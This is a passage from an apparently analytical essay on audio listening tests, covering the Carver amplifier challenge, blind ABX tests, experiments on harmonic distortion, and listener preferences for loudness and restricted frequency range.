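What the listeners were hearing is less clear, because the experimenters had matched the levels only at 1,000 hertz. The experimenters themselves noticed a difference mostly in the treble, where the Adcom sometimes sounded ragged and sometimes just a bit louder. An electrostatic loudspeaker's impedance falls at high frequencies, so an amplifier with a high output impedance delivers less treble to it. The listeners may have recognized the VTLs by a slight loss of treble rather than by distortion.

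The experimenters didn't have the panel vote on which amplifier sounded better. They themselves thought the VTLs sounded more natural on most classical recordings, while the Adcom sometimes made popular music more exciting. Stroe's ABX comparison of microphone preamplifiers also found audible differences, but it doesn't show which preamplifiers listeners preferred.

### The Carver Challenge

In 1985 Bob Carver, whose company made transistor amplifiers for the mass market, told Stereophile that he could make his $700 model sound the same as any amplifier the magazine chose. The magazine chose an expensive Conrad-Johnson tube amplifier. Stereophile says it kept the name secret at the time to spare the manufacturer embarrassment.

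To match the two amplifiers, Carver fed both the same signal and connected a small loudspeaker between their output terminals. The loudspeaker played only the difference between the two outputs, so it would have been silent if they were identical. He then adjusted his own amplifier to make the remaining sound as faint as possible. According to Stereophile, the adjustments included half a dozen controls for the strength of individual harmonics. He reduced the difference to about 0.3 percent of either amplifier's output on the first day (a reduction of 50 decibels) and to about 0.03 percent on the next (70 decibels).

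Holt and the magazine's publisher, Larry Archibald, then listened in Holt's house and still heard differences. Carver insisted there shouldn't be any, but when he measured again, the cancellation had dropped to 35 decibels. In the hotel room where he had made the adjustments, the tube amplifier had been running from a transformer that couldn't supply enough current, so he had copied an amplifier that wasn't working properly. This suggests Holt and Archibald had good hearing, because they reported a difference before anyone knew it could be measured.

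Carver started again. At one stage his amplifier had clearer bass than the Conrad-Johnson, and he had to muddy it by cutting the power available below 30 hertz. After he got the cancellation back to 70 decibels, the listeners spent an afternoon, an evening and part of the next day trying to find a difference, then gave up. Stereophile declared the two amplifiers "sonically identical".

Holt acknowledged that nobody had listened blind. He argued that any prejudice would have worked against Carver, since he and his colleagues wanted him to fail. That is fair, but by the end they also knew how good the measurements were. The result supports R. Steven Mintz's argument that a designer can get a particular sound from either tubes or transistors. It doesn't show which part of the tube amplifier's sound appealed to the listeners, because Carver copied all of it at once. Stereophile reported his estimate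 that frequency response made up only about a quarter of the significant differences between the amplifiers.

Carver put a version of the modified amplifier, the M1.0t, into production, and in 1987 Stereophile compared it with the same Conrad-Johnson. Atkinson later wrote on Stereophile's website that the cancellation reached only 36 decibels, and only in the midrange. A 36-decibel cancellation leaves a difference of about 1.6 percent. The two amplifiers sounded most different in the bass. For a series of blind trials, Carver added about 15 feet of thin cable to his amplifier's output. The cable's resistance raised the output impedance and made the two amplifiers sound more alike.

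Holt identified the amplifiers correctly in four trials out of five. Someone guessing would do at least that well 19 percent of the time, so the score proves little. Holt acknowledged this in Stereophile, but he was troubled that differences he had earlier described as "dramatic" had become very small.

Gamma Electronics' *The Carver Amplifier Controversy Four and a Half Years Later* (1987), from the rival magazine The Audio Critic, accused Stereophile of never testing Carver's hand-adjusted prototype against the other two amplifiers, even though its reviewers had the prototype available. Without that test, nobody could tell whether the production model was a poor copy or the Conrad-Johnson had changed as its tubes aged. Atkinson has since rejected the ageing explanation. In 1986, Harvey Rosenberg, who made a tube amplifier himself, had questioned in Gaton and Rosenberg's *Responses to the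 1985 "Carver Challenge"* whether a factory could reproduce such careful adjustments. His doubt was reasonable, because matching two amplifiers to 70 decibels means matching their gains to within 0.03 percent.

The Audio Critic's article also offered a version of the popular explanation of tube sound. It described the Conrad-Johnson as a mild signal processor and claimed that some audiophiles preferred it for that reason, but gave no listening test to support this.

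### The Stereo Review test

David Clark, whose switch box had once revealed the answer, organized the best-known amplifier test of the period for Stereo Review (1987). The devices ranged in price from a Pioneer receiver at about $220 to the Futterman OTL-1, a tube amplifier with no output transformer, which cost $12,000 according to Vanity Fair.

The magazine concluded that the results showed no audible differences between these amplifiers under these conditions, and that any distinctive sound an amplifier might have was too slight to be a good reason to choose it. It left open whether other amplifiers would give a different result. Most of the panel approved of the method, including some who had believed that amplifiers sound different.

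During the blind comparisons, one panellist wrote that the Futterman was "cleaner, sweeter sounding" than a Hafler transistor amplifier. This is weak evidence of a blind preference, because the comment names the amplifiers and the listener probably knew which was which. An ABX test allows this, because only the identity of X has to stay secret. Another panellist was amazed at how similar the Hafler sounded to a $2,000 Mark Levinson.

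Rosenberg, whose company made the Futterman, attacked the test in Stereophile's *Why Amplifiers Sound the Same*. He said he had told Clark not to use 4-ohm Magnepan loudspeakers, which were the wrong load for his amplifier, and had recommended the MartinLogan model that the Pomona group later used. He also complained that Clark had not measured the panel's hearing or described the room's acoustics. The complaint about hearing is reasonable, because a panel that can't hear small faults will think everything sounds alike. The complaint about loudspeakers is less convincing, because a load that made the Futterman perform badly should have made it easier to tell from the other amplifiers.

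### How much a failed test shows

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Listening tests with few trials have little power when the effect is small. A listener who hears the difference between two amplifiers on one trial in five and guesses on the rest will be right 60 percent of the time on average. Passing the usual 16-trial test takes 12 correct answers, which this listener will get only about one time in six. The other five times, the tester will probably report that the listener couldn't hear a difference.

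More trials solve the problem, but the tester would need about 155 to give the same listener a four-in-five chance of passing, with a similar risk of passing a guesser. At San Mateo each person had seven. To do convincingly better than chance, a listener had to get all seven right, and somebody who is right 60 percent of the time does that less than 3 percent of the time. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a person's hearing from their individual score on that test.

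Pooling all the listeners' answers gives much more statistical power but hides which listeners could hear a difference. If 25 of the 505 listeners had answered perfectly and the rest had guessed, about 52.5 percent of all answers would have been correct. The total would also have been about the same if every listener had done slightly better than chance.

Picking out the high scorers afterwards doesn't show that they heard a difference, because a large group of guessers will always include some high scorers. Clark ran another test at an engineering convention in 1988, with about 130 listeners and three amplifiers, one of them a VTL. The group did no better than chance, but the reviewer Michael Fremer got five out of five and Atkinson got four out of five. Atkinson combined the two scores into nine out of ten. But if all 130 listeners took five trials, about four of them would have got all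 five right by guessing.

The remedy is to test the high scorers again, as one of Stereophile's readers suggested after San Mateo. Only listeners who can hear the difference are likely to keep scoring well. Without a second test, an experimenter can claim success after almost any result. Boston Audio Society's *Wishful Thinking* describes a later Stereophile experiment on treatments meant to improve compact discs. Listeners were right in only 48.3 percent of 3,222 trials, but Atkinson still maintained that some had heard a difference.

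Anything that spoils a test can produce a null result, one that shows no effect. But a null result is still evidence when the same listeners can detect a small fault that the experimenter added on purpose, so the Pomona experimenters went too far in calling null results "essentially uninterpretable".

### The dispute over blind testing

Atkinson once believed in blind tests. He recalls in *John Atkinson sets the stage* that in a 1978 test organized by the reviewer Martin Colloms, he couldn't tell a Quad 405 from two other amplifiers, one of which used tubes. He accepted the result, sold his own expensive amplifier and bought a 405. He came to regard this as "the biggest mistake of my audiophile career". After taking part in several more blind tests, he concluded that the procedure itself can hide small but real differences.

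Holt suggested that this might happen because people in a formal test sit in an unfamiliar room, listen through unfamiliar loudspeakers, and must decide quickly while worrying that they will embarrass themselves. He also complained that organizers recruit people who claim to hear differences instead of people who have shown they can.

Experimenters can test some of these complaints, and Smith, Peterson and Jackson (1980), in *Are Those Ears Really Golden?*, had already done so with transistor amplifiers. Seventeen listeners, six of whom said they had "golden ears", gave 1,104 answers at matched levels and got 49.1 percent of them right. Those six did no better than the others. Neither doubling the listening time nor changing the loudspeakers, the volume or the kind of music improved the scores significantly.

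The method of switching mattered a great deal. In the early trials, the operator switched once, in the middle of a half-minute passage. When Smith and his colleagues secretly made one amplifier a decibel louder, the listeners didn't notice, and got 44 percent of 72 answers right. The experimenters then let the listener switch back and forth without a pause for up to three minutes, and every answer was correct.

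This supports the critics to some extent. Moir's listeners and the San Mateo audience heard each excerpt once through each amplifier, with a gap in between, so they could easily have missed a difference of a decibel or so. But the way to fix that was the rapid switching that the critics objected to. When Smith and colleagues matched the levels again and let the listeners keep the switch, they still couldn't tell two good transistor amplifiers apart, and got only 45 percent of 96 answers right.

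Stress doesn't explain Holt's own experience very well either. By the time his blind trials began, he had listened informally to the M1.0t and the Conrad-Johnson for about an hour, and the "dramatic" differences had already disappeared. At first he blamed the extra wiring and the switch, but the differences didn't return when he went back to a direct connection. The Pomona listeners, most of whom had no special experience, did well in a blind test. It seems that people can hear large enough differences under blind conditions.

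Atkinson's regret about selling his amplifier is hard to interpret because he always knew which amplifier he was listening to. People who notice differences in sighted listening are sincere about what they hear, but they can be mistaken about the cause. Carlstrom (1986) made this point from experience in *The Double-Blind Debate #1*. He said that he too had once had the "golden-ear experience" and found himself deceived, though he also had a commercial interest in blind testing because he worked for a company that sold ABX equipment.

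If people need weeks to hear a difference, blind tests should run longer, and Holt described how to do it. The organizer would seal three amplifiers in identical boxes, adding weights and heaters so that nobody could identify them by mass or temperature. Volunteers would take one home, use it for as long as they liked, and write a review. Holt declined to organize this himself, saying that it would prove nothing to people who already knew how it would turn out and wouldn't convince the others. But consistent descriptions of the boxes would have been much better evidence than anything the critics of blind testing had at the time.

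### Which tests measured liking

Of these tests, only Moir's recorded what blind listeners preferred. Atkinson chose not to ask about preference at San Mateo, arguing that opposite tastes would cancel out in the totals. Moir had avoided that problem by reporting each listener's votes separately. Smith and colleagues left preference out to keep personal taste from affecting the results.

Detection tests still provide evidence about preference when listeners fail them. People who can't tell two amplifiers apart have no basis in the sound for preferring one. If they pay extra for tubes, they are responding to something else, such as the look of the tubes or a good review.

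The favourable opinions of tube amplifiers in this literature come mostly from people who knew which amplifier they were hearing. Atkinson liked the VTL, and Holt and Archibald thought that the Conrad-Johnson sounded much better than Carver's unmodified amplifier. Carver mostly agreed with them, even though he had every reason to prefer his own product. The listeners liked the Conrad-Johnson overall but not all of its errors, since they thought its bass was worse than that of Carver's modified amplifier.

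Moir's test doesn't show whether people would prefer a tube amplifier that distorts a lot. A blind preference test of a single-ended amplifier could answer that, but if listeners chose it, the result wouldn't show whether they liked the harmonics or the altered tonal balance. To test the distortion alone, experimenters have to add it to a recording and keep everything else the same.

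## Whether listeners like harmonic distortion when nothing else changes

Two real amplifiers never differ only in their distortion, so comparing them can't show whether listeners like the distortion. In Stereophile, Keith Howard recommended using a computer to add distortion to the recording. The player, amplifier and loudspeakers then stay the same, so any difference must come from the recording.

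A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the size of the signal at one instant. The software replaces every number with a slightly different one, following a curve like those that describe real amplifiers. Stereophile's *Euphonic Distortion* gives the curve that adds a second harmonic 10 percent as large as a full-scale tone:

y = x + 0.2·x² − 0.1

Subtracting 0.1 cancels the constant voltage that comes from squaring the tone. With a chord, the curve also produces intermodulation, as a real amplifier would.

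The experimenter still has to match levels, because some curves change the loudness too. Adding a 1 percent third harmonic to a full-scale tone requires this one:

y = 0.97·x + 0.04·x³

In quiet music the cubic term is almost zero, so the signal is 3 percent too small. This difference of about a quarter of a decibel is larger than the level mismatches that have misled listeners in other tests.

Computed distortion is also simpler than the distortion of a real tube amplifier. In Howard's software, a given input value always produces the same output value, whereas a transformer's output depends partly on the signal a moment earlier. Most tube amplifiers have an output transformer, so these experiments test the harmonics that people credit for tube sound, but not everything a tube amplifier does to the signal.

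### Hiraga's claim

Jean Hiraga claimed that the right distortion makes music sound more natural, which is a bolder claim than the popular explanation of tube sound, that listeners enjoy an inaccuracy. In *Amplifier Musicality*, Hiraga (1977) argued that the pattern of the harmonics matters more than their total size. He thought the best pattern has every harmonic, odd and even, each weaker than the one before. He thought this applied even when the distortion was extremely small, and compared it to people's preference for Vichy mineral water over distilled water.

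Hiraga measured six transistor amplifiers and five tube amplifiers with a 200-hertz tone at 3 watts, and compared the measurements with how the amplifiers sounded. A transistor amplifier with 1.5 percent distortion in a regular pattern sounded better to him than two with less distortion, and a tube amplifier with no second harmonic sounded very unpleasant, so he wasn't simply favouring tubes. But he described no blinding or level matching, and he relied on reputation for some amplifiers.

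His most nearly controlled comparison used a triode amplifier that had 2 percent distortion without feedback. Adding 6 decibels of feedback lowered the measured distortion, but he thought the middle and high frequencies sounded worse. That much feedback also halves an amplifier's gain and roughly halves its output impedance, so the loudness and tonal balance had probably changed as well.

Hiraga's theory came from the acoustics researcher Harry Olson, who had shown that a pure tone sounds more musical with a series of declining harmonics added. Heyser (1976), in *Harmonic Distortion*, had already explained why this doesn't carry over to music. He agreed that harmonics can enrich a dull pure tone. But an instrument's tone already contains harmonics, and a distorting amplifier produces further tones from each of them.

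Hiraga said that his best triode amplifier passed a violin's harmonics intact, while a low-distortion transistor amplifier would cut off many of them. In a discussion on Gamma Electronics, an engineer checked this using an imaginary violin note with only three components, at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 hertz. The transistor amplifier added tones one ten-thousandth as large as the originals. The triode amplifier's second harmonics were a tenth as large as the originals, and it added tones that were not in the original note, including ones at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 hertz. The engineer concluded that if listeners preferred the triode amplifier, they preferred a badly altered violin.

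Hiraga replied that the effect works only when THD is below about 3 percent. Another critic in the same discussion had read about 9 percent THD from the graph for that triode amplifier, which would put Hiraga's best example well above his own limit.

Howard tested the claim by adding distortion to seven recordings, including a flute, a violin, a harpsichord and a vocal quartet. As he reported in Stereophile, he made four distorted versions of each:

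- Hiraga's full series of declining harmonics, at a high level
- the same series at a tenth of the size
- only the odd harmonics from the full series
- only the even harmonics from the full series

He compared them with a copy run through the same software with almost no distortion added, so that listeners couldn't identify the distorted versions by side effects of the processing.

None of the distorted versions sounded better to Howard than the clean copy. The full series added a "dirtiness" that he didn't find unpleasant, though it clouded the sound. At a tenth of the size, the full series was hard to tell from the clean copy. The odd harmonics alone added a tiring edge, and the even harmonics alone sounded unnatural. Both annoyed him more than the full series did, although they contained less distortion.

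Howard partly agreed with Hiraga that the pattern of harmonics matters more than the amount of distortion, but no pattern sounded better to him than no distortion. His dislike of the even harmonics also counts against the idea that they give tubes their warmth. Most of his recordings were of solo instruments, where the argument that harmonics are consonant should be strongest.

Howard was the only listener, though, and he confirmed in Stereophile's *Follow-Up* (2006) that the listening was informal and not blind. He also said that his software hadn't kept the original signal at exactly the same level in every version. According to a measure he quoted, which was developed from blind listening tests, all four patterns should have been inaudible. He may have heard real differences that the measure missed, heard small changes in loudness, or imagined the differences.

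### A favourite with 0.02 percent distortion

An audio blogger who calls himself Archimago ran a larger, blind test over the internet, described in *Blind Test Results Part I* (2020). He made four versions of each of four pieces of music and matched their average levels to within 0.01 decibels. Version A had 0.3 percent THD, B had almost none, C had 0.02 percent and D had about 3 percent. In each distorted version the harmonics declined smoothly, roughly as Hiraga recommended. People downloaded the files, listened on their own equipment and ranked the versions from best to worst. More than 6,000 people saw the invitation, and 67 sent in results.

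*Blind Test Results Part II* (2020) reports that 12 of the 67 respondents, or 18 percent, heard no difference. The true share is probably higher, since people who hear no difference have little reason to fill in a survey. Archimago left these 12 out of his main analysis because he suspected they had just submitted the versions in alphabetical order.

The remaining 55 tended to rank the two cleaner versions above the two more distorted ones. Random rankings would produce a pattern this uneven about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.061), so this is only suggestive evidence that listeners preferred low distortion. Listeners didn't strongly dislike heavy distortion either. One reader counted 24 rankings that put the 3 percent version first or second, compared with the 27 or 28 expected from guessing.

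Listeners ranked the version with 0.02 percent distortion highest, above the one with almost none. Only its rankings differed significantly from chance (p below 0.05). Archimago suggested that its second and third harmonics might have been just strong enough to please listeners, while its harsher high harmonics were too weak to hear. If so, this blind test would support the popular explanation of tube sound.

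Archimago also suggested a more mundane explanation, the order of the files. Version C always came right after the clean version B, so a listener who couldn't tell them apart might have heard two good versions in a row and chosen the second. The letters also stood for the same versions in all four pieces, so a listener's first impression could influence later judgments. In *Blind Test Results Part III* (2020), one participant admitted to looking for reasons to put each set in the same order as the first. Shuffling the letters for each piece and each listener would have prevented both problems.

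Archimago also ran many statistical tests. If nobody could hear a difference and he tested each of the four versions separately, at least one would come out as significant by chance nearly one time in five. He also compared younger and older listeners, headphones and loudspeakers, musicians and engineers, and several other groups. He found extra support for pleasing distortion in seven people who said that their preferences didn't follow the amount of distortion, but with this many groups, at least one was likely to show an interesting result by chance. The preference for version C justifies another test with the files shuffled, but it isn't good evidence that people like 0.02 percent distortion.

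The average could also hide opposite tastes among listeners. On the audio review site 6moons, an amplifier designer estimates that about a third of his customers like amplifiers that produce mainly second-harmonic distortion, a third like mainly third-harmonic, and the rest like neither or both. He calls the estimate anecdotal and adds that customers sometimes change their minds.

Archimago's results don't show that such groups exist. At least three people ranked the versions from most distorted to least, and one of them praised the "space and depth" of the distorted ones. But there are 24 possible orders, so if all 55 people guessed, two or three would be expected to choose that one. Five people ranked the versions from cleanest to most distorted. If everyone guessed, five or more would choose this order about 8 percent of the time.

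One participant repeated the test after his son had disguised the files. He had liked the 0.3 percent version best the first time, and he chose it again for three of the four pieces. Someone guessing would do that about one time in twenty. He may have liked the distortion, but it would take many more than four trials to find out.

### How much distortion people notice in music

Listeners can enjoy 0.02 percent distortion only if they can hear it, and other experiments suggest that most people can't. The main reason is masking, in which a loud tone makes fainter tones close to it in frequency harder to hear. The second and third harmonics are close to the original note, so the note tends to mask them, while higher harmonics are farther away and easier to notice. Music also has many other tones that can cover the distortion. One of Archimago's participants reported hearing 0.5 percent distortion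 on a pure tone but missing 3 to 5 percent in music.

In February 2026 the product-testing site RTINGS and the audio researcher Sean Olive published *The Surprising Truth About Headphone Distortion*. Lelièvre and Olive recorded three headphones playing two songs at volumes from 85 to more than 110 dBA (decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies). They corrected the recordings for tonal balance, set them to equal loudness and played them back at 83 dBA. Listeners could therefore hear the distortion a headphone produces at high volume while listening at a lower one.

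Thirteen people, nine of them trained to hear distortion, took ABX tests comparing these recordings with the original music. After a right answer, the software switched to a recording made at a lower volume, with less distortion. After a wrong answer, it switched to one made at a higher volume. On average, people began to notice the distortion only in recordings made at 104 to 112 dBA (one passage in the article gives 98 to 112). Most people listen at 70 to 85 dBA.

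In a second experiment, nine people rated how closely recordings of five headphones, made at 94 dBA, resembled the clean original. The original was also hidden among the recordings. It got the highest average score, but five listeners rated at least one headphone higher on average than the original. Only one person gave the original full marks every time.

In *The Great Distortion Delusion*, J. Gordon Holt objected to studies like this, complaining that researchers should be testing people who claim to hear tiny amounts of distortion, not proving that other people can't. Lelièvre and Olive did find unusual listeners. One had an average threshold of 92.5 dBA, at least 10 decibels below anybody else's. Another told two headphones apart in nine trials out of ten. There was about a 7 percent chance that at least one of the seven people taking that test would do that well by guessing, but the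 same listener had also done very well in the first experiment. Background noise in some of the recordings may have helped both listeners.

Lelièvre and Olive concluded that distortion doesn't affect which of these headphones people would prefer, because people can't like or dislike something they don't hear. Their paper *Distortion, Audibility, And Preferences* describes a 2012 study in which listeners preferred some headphones with higher measured distortion, even after the researchers had equalized the tonal balance. Despite the apparent taste for distortion, this result is consistent with their conclusion, because much of the distortion was at low frequencies, where the ear may be less sensitive to it.

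However, these headphones mostly had less than 1 percent THD when Lelièvre and Olive measured them at 94 dBA. A single-ended tube amplifier can produce several percent at full power, so the study doesn't show that such an amplifier's distortion is inaudible.

### Which distortions make music sound worse

Lee and Geddes (2003), in *Auditory Perception of Nonlinear Distortion*, tested much larger amounts and, unlike most researchers, let listeners rate distortion as an improvement. They computed 21 distorted versions of a 15-second passage from *The Phantom of the Opera*, with a male singer and orchestra. In a double-blind test, 34 people rated each version at least three times and could replay the original whenever they liked. A rating of 0 meant the distortion was imperceptible, 2 meant slightly annoying and 4 meant very annoying. A rating of about −0.6 or lower meant "better than reference."

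Listeners as a group showed no sign of liking the distortion. Every version's average rating was above zero, ranging from 0.10 to 4.18, so they either didn't notice the distortion or disliked it.

The amount of distortion predicted the ratings very poorly. A version with 51 percent THD scored 0.37 (imperceptible), while one with 0.02 percent scored 2.31 (slightly annoying). THD describes what happens to one loud tone, but music is mostly quieter, and a curve that is badly bent at the extremes can be nearly straight in the middle. The version with 0.02 percent had a tiny step in its curve instead of a smooth bend, similar to the crossover distortion in some transistor amplifiers. Such a step affects quiet music as well as loud music and produces high harmonics that are hard to mask.

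Over all 21 versions, higher THD went with slightly less annoyance (a correlation of −0.42). This more likely reflects the choice of versions than a liking for distortion, because some versions with very low THD had steps in their curves.

Geddes and Lee proposed a different measure, which Howard later applied to his four patterns. If T(x) is the curve relating output to input, the measure is:

G = √( ∫ cos²(πx/2) · [T″(x)]² dx ), taken from x = −1 to x = 1

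T″(x) is large where the curve bends sharply, and the cosine term gives more weight to bends near the middle, where quiet music lies. For the curve y = x + a·x², T″ equals 2a everywhere and the formula gives G = 2a. A second harmonic of 10 percent needs a = 0.2, so G is 0.4. Lee and Geddes expected distortion with G below 1 to be imperceptible.

One of their versions was almost exactly this case, with a smooth curve, a THD of 9.6 percent and a G of 0.40. Its average rating was 0.11. This result is the most relevant to the popular explanation of tube sound. It suggests that even 10 percent of smooth, low-order distortion, more than most single-ended amplifiers produce in normal use, can go unnoticed in a piece of orchestral music.

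The evidence for the measure is weaker than this example suggests. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.68 for all 21 versions, and rose to 0.95 only after Lee and Geddes dropped three versions whose ratings it predicted badly. They had also designed the measure themselves. The ratings don't depend on the measure, but Lee and Geddes used only one passage of music, which is a bigger limitation. They also don't describe matching the loudness of each version, but any louder version should have had an unfair advantage, and none was rated above the original.

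Tan, Moore and Zacharov (2003) matched the loudness of the versions they compared in *The Effect of Nonlinear Distortion on the Perceived Quality of Music*. Ten people rated speech and a few seconds of jazz with 32 kinds and amounts of distortion, from 1 (very distorted) to 10 (clean). For every kind, the ratings fell as the distortion increased. When hard clipping cut off the peaks 10 percent of the time, the jazz scored about 3.1. Soft clipping had only a small effect. This helps to explain why an overloaded tube amplifier may sound better than an overloaded transistor amplifier even if nobody enjoys the distortion.

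Each listener's ratings of the jazz had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the group's average, which makes it unlikely that large groups of listeners hear distortion differently. But Tan and colleagues had labelled the top of the scale "clean, completely undistorted" and played examples of what they meant before the test, so someone who loved the distorted jazz would still have had to give it a low score.

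Tan and colleagues mention that some distortion can improve sound quality, and cite research on small loudspeakers. A small loudspeaker can't play a 50-hertz bass note properly, but it can play the note's harmonics at 100, 150 and 200 hertz. The ear infers the missing note from these harmonics, so adding them makes the bass seem deeper. Here the distortion makes up for bass that the loudspeaker has lost, and what the listener hears may be closer to the original. Howard saw no reason to expect the same benefit from tube amplifiers, which get more complaints than praise for their bass.

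### Guitar amplifiers

Electric guitar is the one clear case where people prefer distortion, often a great deal of it. Guitarists pay for amplifiers that distort in a particular way, and their audiences like the result.

A guitar amplifier, though, is part of the instrument, so it has no finished performance to reproduce. Guitarists choose the guitar, the amplifier and its settings together, by ear, to get the sound they want. The amplifier does a job similar to that of a violin's wooden body, which strengthens some of the strings' harmonics and weakens others, and people consider those changes part of the violin's sound rather than errors.

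Guitarists also choose notes that suit the distortion. Rock players often leave out the middle note of a chord and play only the root and the fifth, for example an A at 110 hertz and an E at 165. Intermodulation adds tones at the difference and sum of these frequencies. The difference is 55 hertz, an A one octave lower, and the sum is 275 hertz, very close to the C sharp that the player left out. These tones fill in the harmony, whereas intermodulation would add clashing tones to a full chord. Orchestral composers don't choose notes to suit the distortion of a home amplifier.

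Once a studio has recorded the guitar, the distortion is part of the original. A home amplifier that distorted in the same way would alter the guitar a second time, as Howard pointed out in Stereophile, and would also distort every voice and violin it played. A listener who loves the sound of an overdriven guitar amplifier can hear it from a good recording, and a more accurate home amplifier will reproduce it more faithfully.

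## Other inaccuracies that listeners have liked or rejected

Blind listeners have shown little liking for tube distortion, but other inaccuracies in audio might still provide a precedent for raters rewarding pleasing errors. Record makers have competed to make louder records, radio listeners have chosen sound with the treble cut off, and a music professor reported that students increasingly preferred MP3 files to CDs. Experimenters have tested some of these preferences on far more people than Moir's panel included.

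### Loudness

Playing music louder doesn't by itself make it inaccurate, but even a tiny mismatch in level can let an inaccurate device win a comparison that it would otherwise lose. Harry Olson, the acoustics researcher whose theory of harmonics Hiraga had borrowed, gives a standard formula for loudness in *Psychology of Sound Reproduction* (1972):

S = 2^((P − 40)/10)

P is the level in phons, which equal decibels for a 1,000-hertz tone, and S is the loudness in sones, a scale on which twice the number sounds twice as loud. Adding 10 decibels doubles the loudness, and adding 0.15 decibels raises it by 1 percent. Few people would call a 1 percent change "louder", so a listener who responds to it will probably credit something else, such as clearer detail. Larger increases also change the tonal balance, because the ear is less sensitive to bass at low levels, so music sounds fuller when turned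 up.

This makes loudness a better precedent than tube distortion. Listeners respond to loudness without noticing it and mistake it for another quality, much as a rater might mistake an AI answer's length for thoroughness.

Shops rarely match levels, so a manufacturer can profit when listeners mistake louder sound for better sound. *More Evidence that Kids (American and Japanese) Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* (Olive, 2012) describes a loudspeaker with a strong midrange and weak bass. Sean Olive, who then worked for the audio company Harman, inferred from measurements that its maker had wanted it to be the loudest on the shop floor, though the maker may have had other reasons. When Olive matched the levels, the loudspeaker came third out of four, and listeners complained of thin bass.

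Record makers can gain the same advantage with dynamic compression, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds and is unrelated to file compression. A digital recording has a maximum level. Suppose the drum hits reach it and the singing is 12 decibels lower. If an engineer turns down only the drum hits by 6 decibels, he or she can then raise the whole recording by 6 decibels. This returns the drums to the maximum and makes the singing about one and a half times as loud as before. Someone who hears this record straight after an uncompressed one, at the same volume setting, will hear it as louder. Turning it down at home removes the advantage, but the drum hits are still flattened.

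Olive (2010), in *Some New Evidence That Generation Y May Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction*, accuses record executives and producers of forcing artists to compress the life out of their music to have the loudest record on the charts. If he is right, they put the first impression ahead of how the record would sound on every later playing. But this competition for loudness shows only what record makers expected to succeed. Only a blind test at matched volume could show whether buyers liked the compression, disliked it or never noticed it.

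Some music players make this adjustment automatically, which removes the reward for compression. A reader of Olive's 2012 article recommended that many of them do so by default. In another comment, a reader warned that there are apparently ways to trick the loudness meters.

Listeners don't always prefer the louder version when the difference in volume is obvious. Howard Chinn and Philip Eisenberg of the American broadcaster CBS tested this in a large study of radio listeners, published in Proceedings of the I.R.E. (1945). They played classical music to 111 people at peak levels of 50, 60 and 70 decibels. With the full range of frequencies, 72 percent preferred 60 decibels to 50, and only 9 percent preferred 50. Between 60 and 70 decibels, 46 percent preferred the louder version and 27 percent the quieter one. But when Chinn and Eisenberg cut off the highest and lowest frequencies, 49 percent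 preferred the quieter version and 30 percent the louder one. People seem to have a comfortable level and don't want to go far beyond it.

### A restricted range of frequencies

Chinn and Eisenberg were mainly interested in bandwidth, the range of frequencies that a system reproduces. Ordinary radios of the time reproduced little above 5,000 hertz. FM radio could reproduce higher frequencies, but engineers disagreed about whether the public would want to hear them.

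Most of the 498 listeners had answered announcements on a New York radio station. Chinn and Eisenberg furnished a small studio to resemble a living room and hid the loudspeaker behind a thin curtain. Each passage lasted a minute and switched between two versions every ten seconds. Lights numbered 1 and 2 showed which version was playing without revealing its frequency range, and listeners chose the one they found more pleasant. The narrow range ran from about 120 to 5,000 hertz, similar to that of a good radio, and the wide range ran from about 20 to 10,000. Both versions had the same peak level.

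| Listeners and what they heard | Preferred narrow | Preferred wide | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 radio listeners, classical music | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| The same 105, male speech | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| 123 other radio listeners, popular music | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 43 other radio listeners, light music played live | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| 96 owners of FM radios, classical music | 59% | 28% | 13% |
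| 20 professional musicians, classical music | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| The same 20, male speech | 40% | 48% | 12% |

This is much better evidence for a taste for inaccuracy than anything in the tube literature. The listeners didn't know which version was which, and with classical music they chose the less accurate one by almost four to one. The musicians, who knew what an orchestra sounds like, chose it by an even larger margin. However, most preferences were mild. When only the frequency range changed, the 105 radio listeners called their preference strong in about one judgement in eight.

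Two years later, Olson got the opposite result using a live orchestra instead of a loudspeaker. Radio Age's *Listening Tastes Tested*, an account from Olson's employer, RCA, describes a small orchestra in a room built to sound like a living room, separated from the audience by a partition that absorbed everything above 5,000 hertz. Panels in the partition could be turned to let the full sound through. More than 1,000 people took part. According to Audio (1947), 69 percent preferred the full range for popular music and 66 percent preferred it for semi-classical music, while the rest preferred the restricted range.

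The full-range version in Olson's comparison was presumably a little louder, because absorbing the treble removes some of the sound. Despite this small flaw, the comparison clearly shows that his listeners had no general dislike of high frequencies.

C. J. LeBel, who wrote the article in Audio, considered three explanations for the conflict between the studies. The first was that the high frequencies in voices and instruments are unpleasant in themselves, but Olson's result counts against this. The second was that people had grown used to radios with little treble. The third was that the reproducing equipment distorted the sound, and the restricted range removed some of the distortion. LeBel thought the evidence had ruled out the first two explanations and left only the third.

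To see how distortion could make the restricted range a sensible choice, suppose that an instrument plays a tone at 3,000 hertz through a system that distorts. The system adds harmonics at 6,000 and 9,000 hertz. A filter that removes everything above 5,000 hertz gets rid of both and leaves the original tone alone. It also removes any real overtones in that region, so whether the filter helps depends on which is larger:

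- Without the filter, the output above 5,000 hertz is m + d, where m is the music and d is the distortion. The error is d.
- With the filter, the output above 5,000 hertz is zero. The error is the missing music, m.

So the filter makes the output more accurate whenever d has more power than m. Overtones above 5,000 hertz are often faint, so modest distortion can be enough. Listeners might prefer the filter even when d is smaller, if they mind added harshness more than missing sparkle. Olson's 1972 article supports this. It reports that people tolerate less distortion as the frequency range widens, and that distortion in a system covering the whole range must be below 1 percent to be imperceptible.

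Part of Chinn and Eisenberg's data fits the distortion explanation. Intermodulation grows as music gets denser, so cutting the treble should help a large orchestra most. Their listeners preferred the narrow range by 43 percentage points for a 40-piece orchestra, 14 for a 29-piece orchestra with singers, and 1 for a 16-piece band, but 6 for a solo piano. The music and the listeners also differed between these tests, so the pattern could have other causes.

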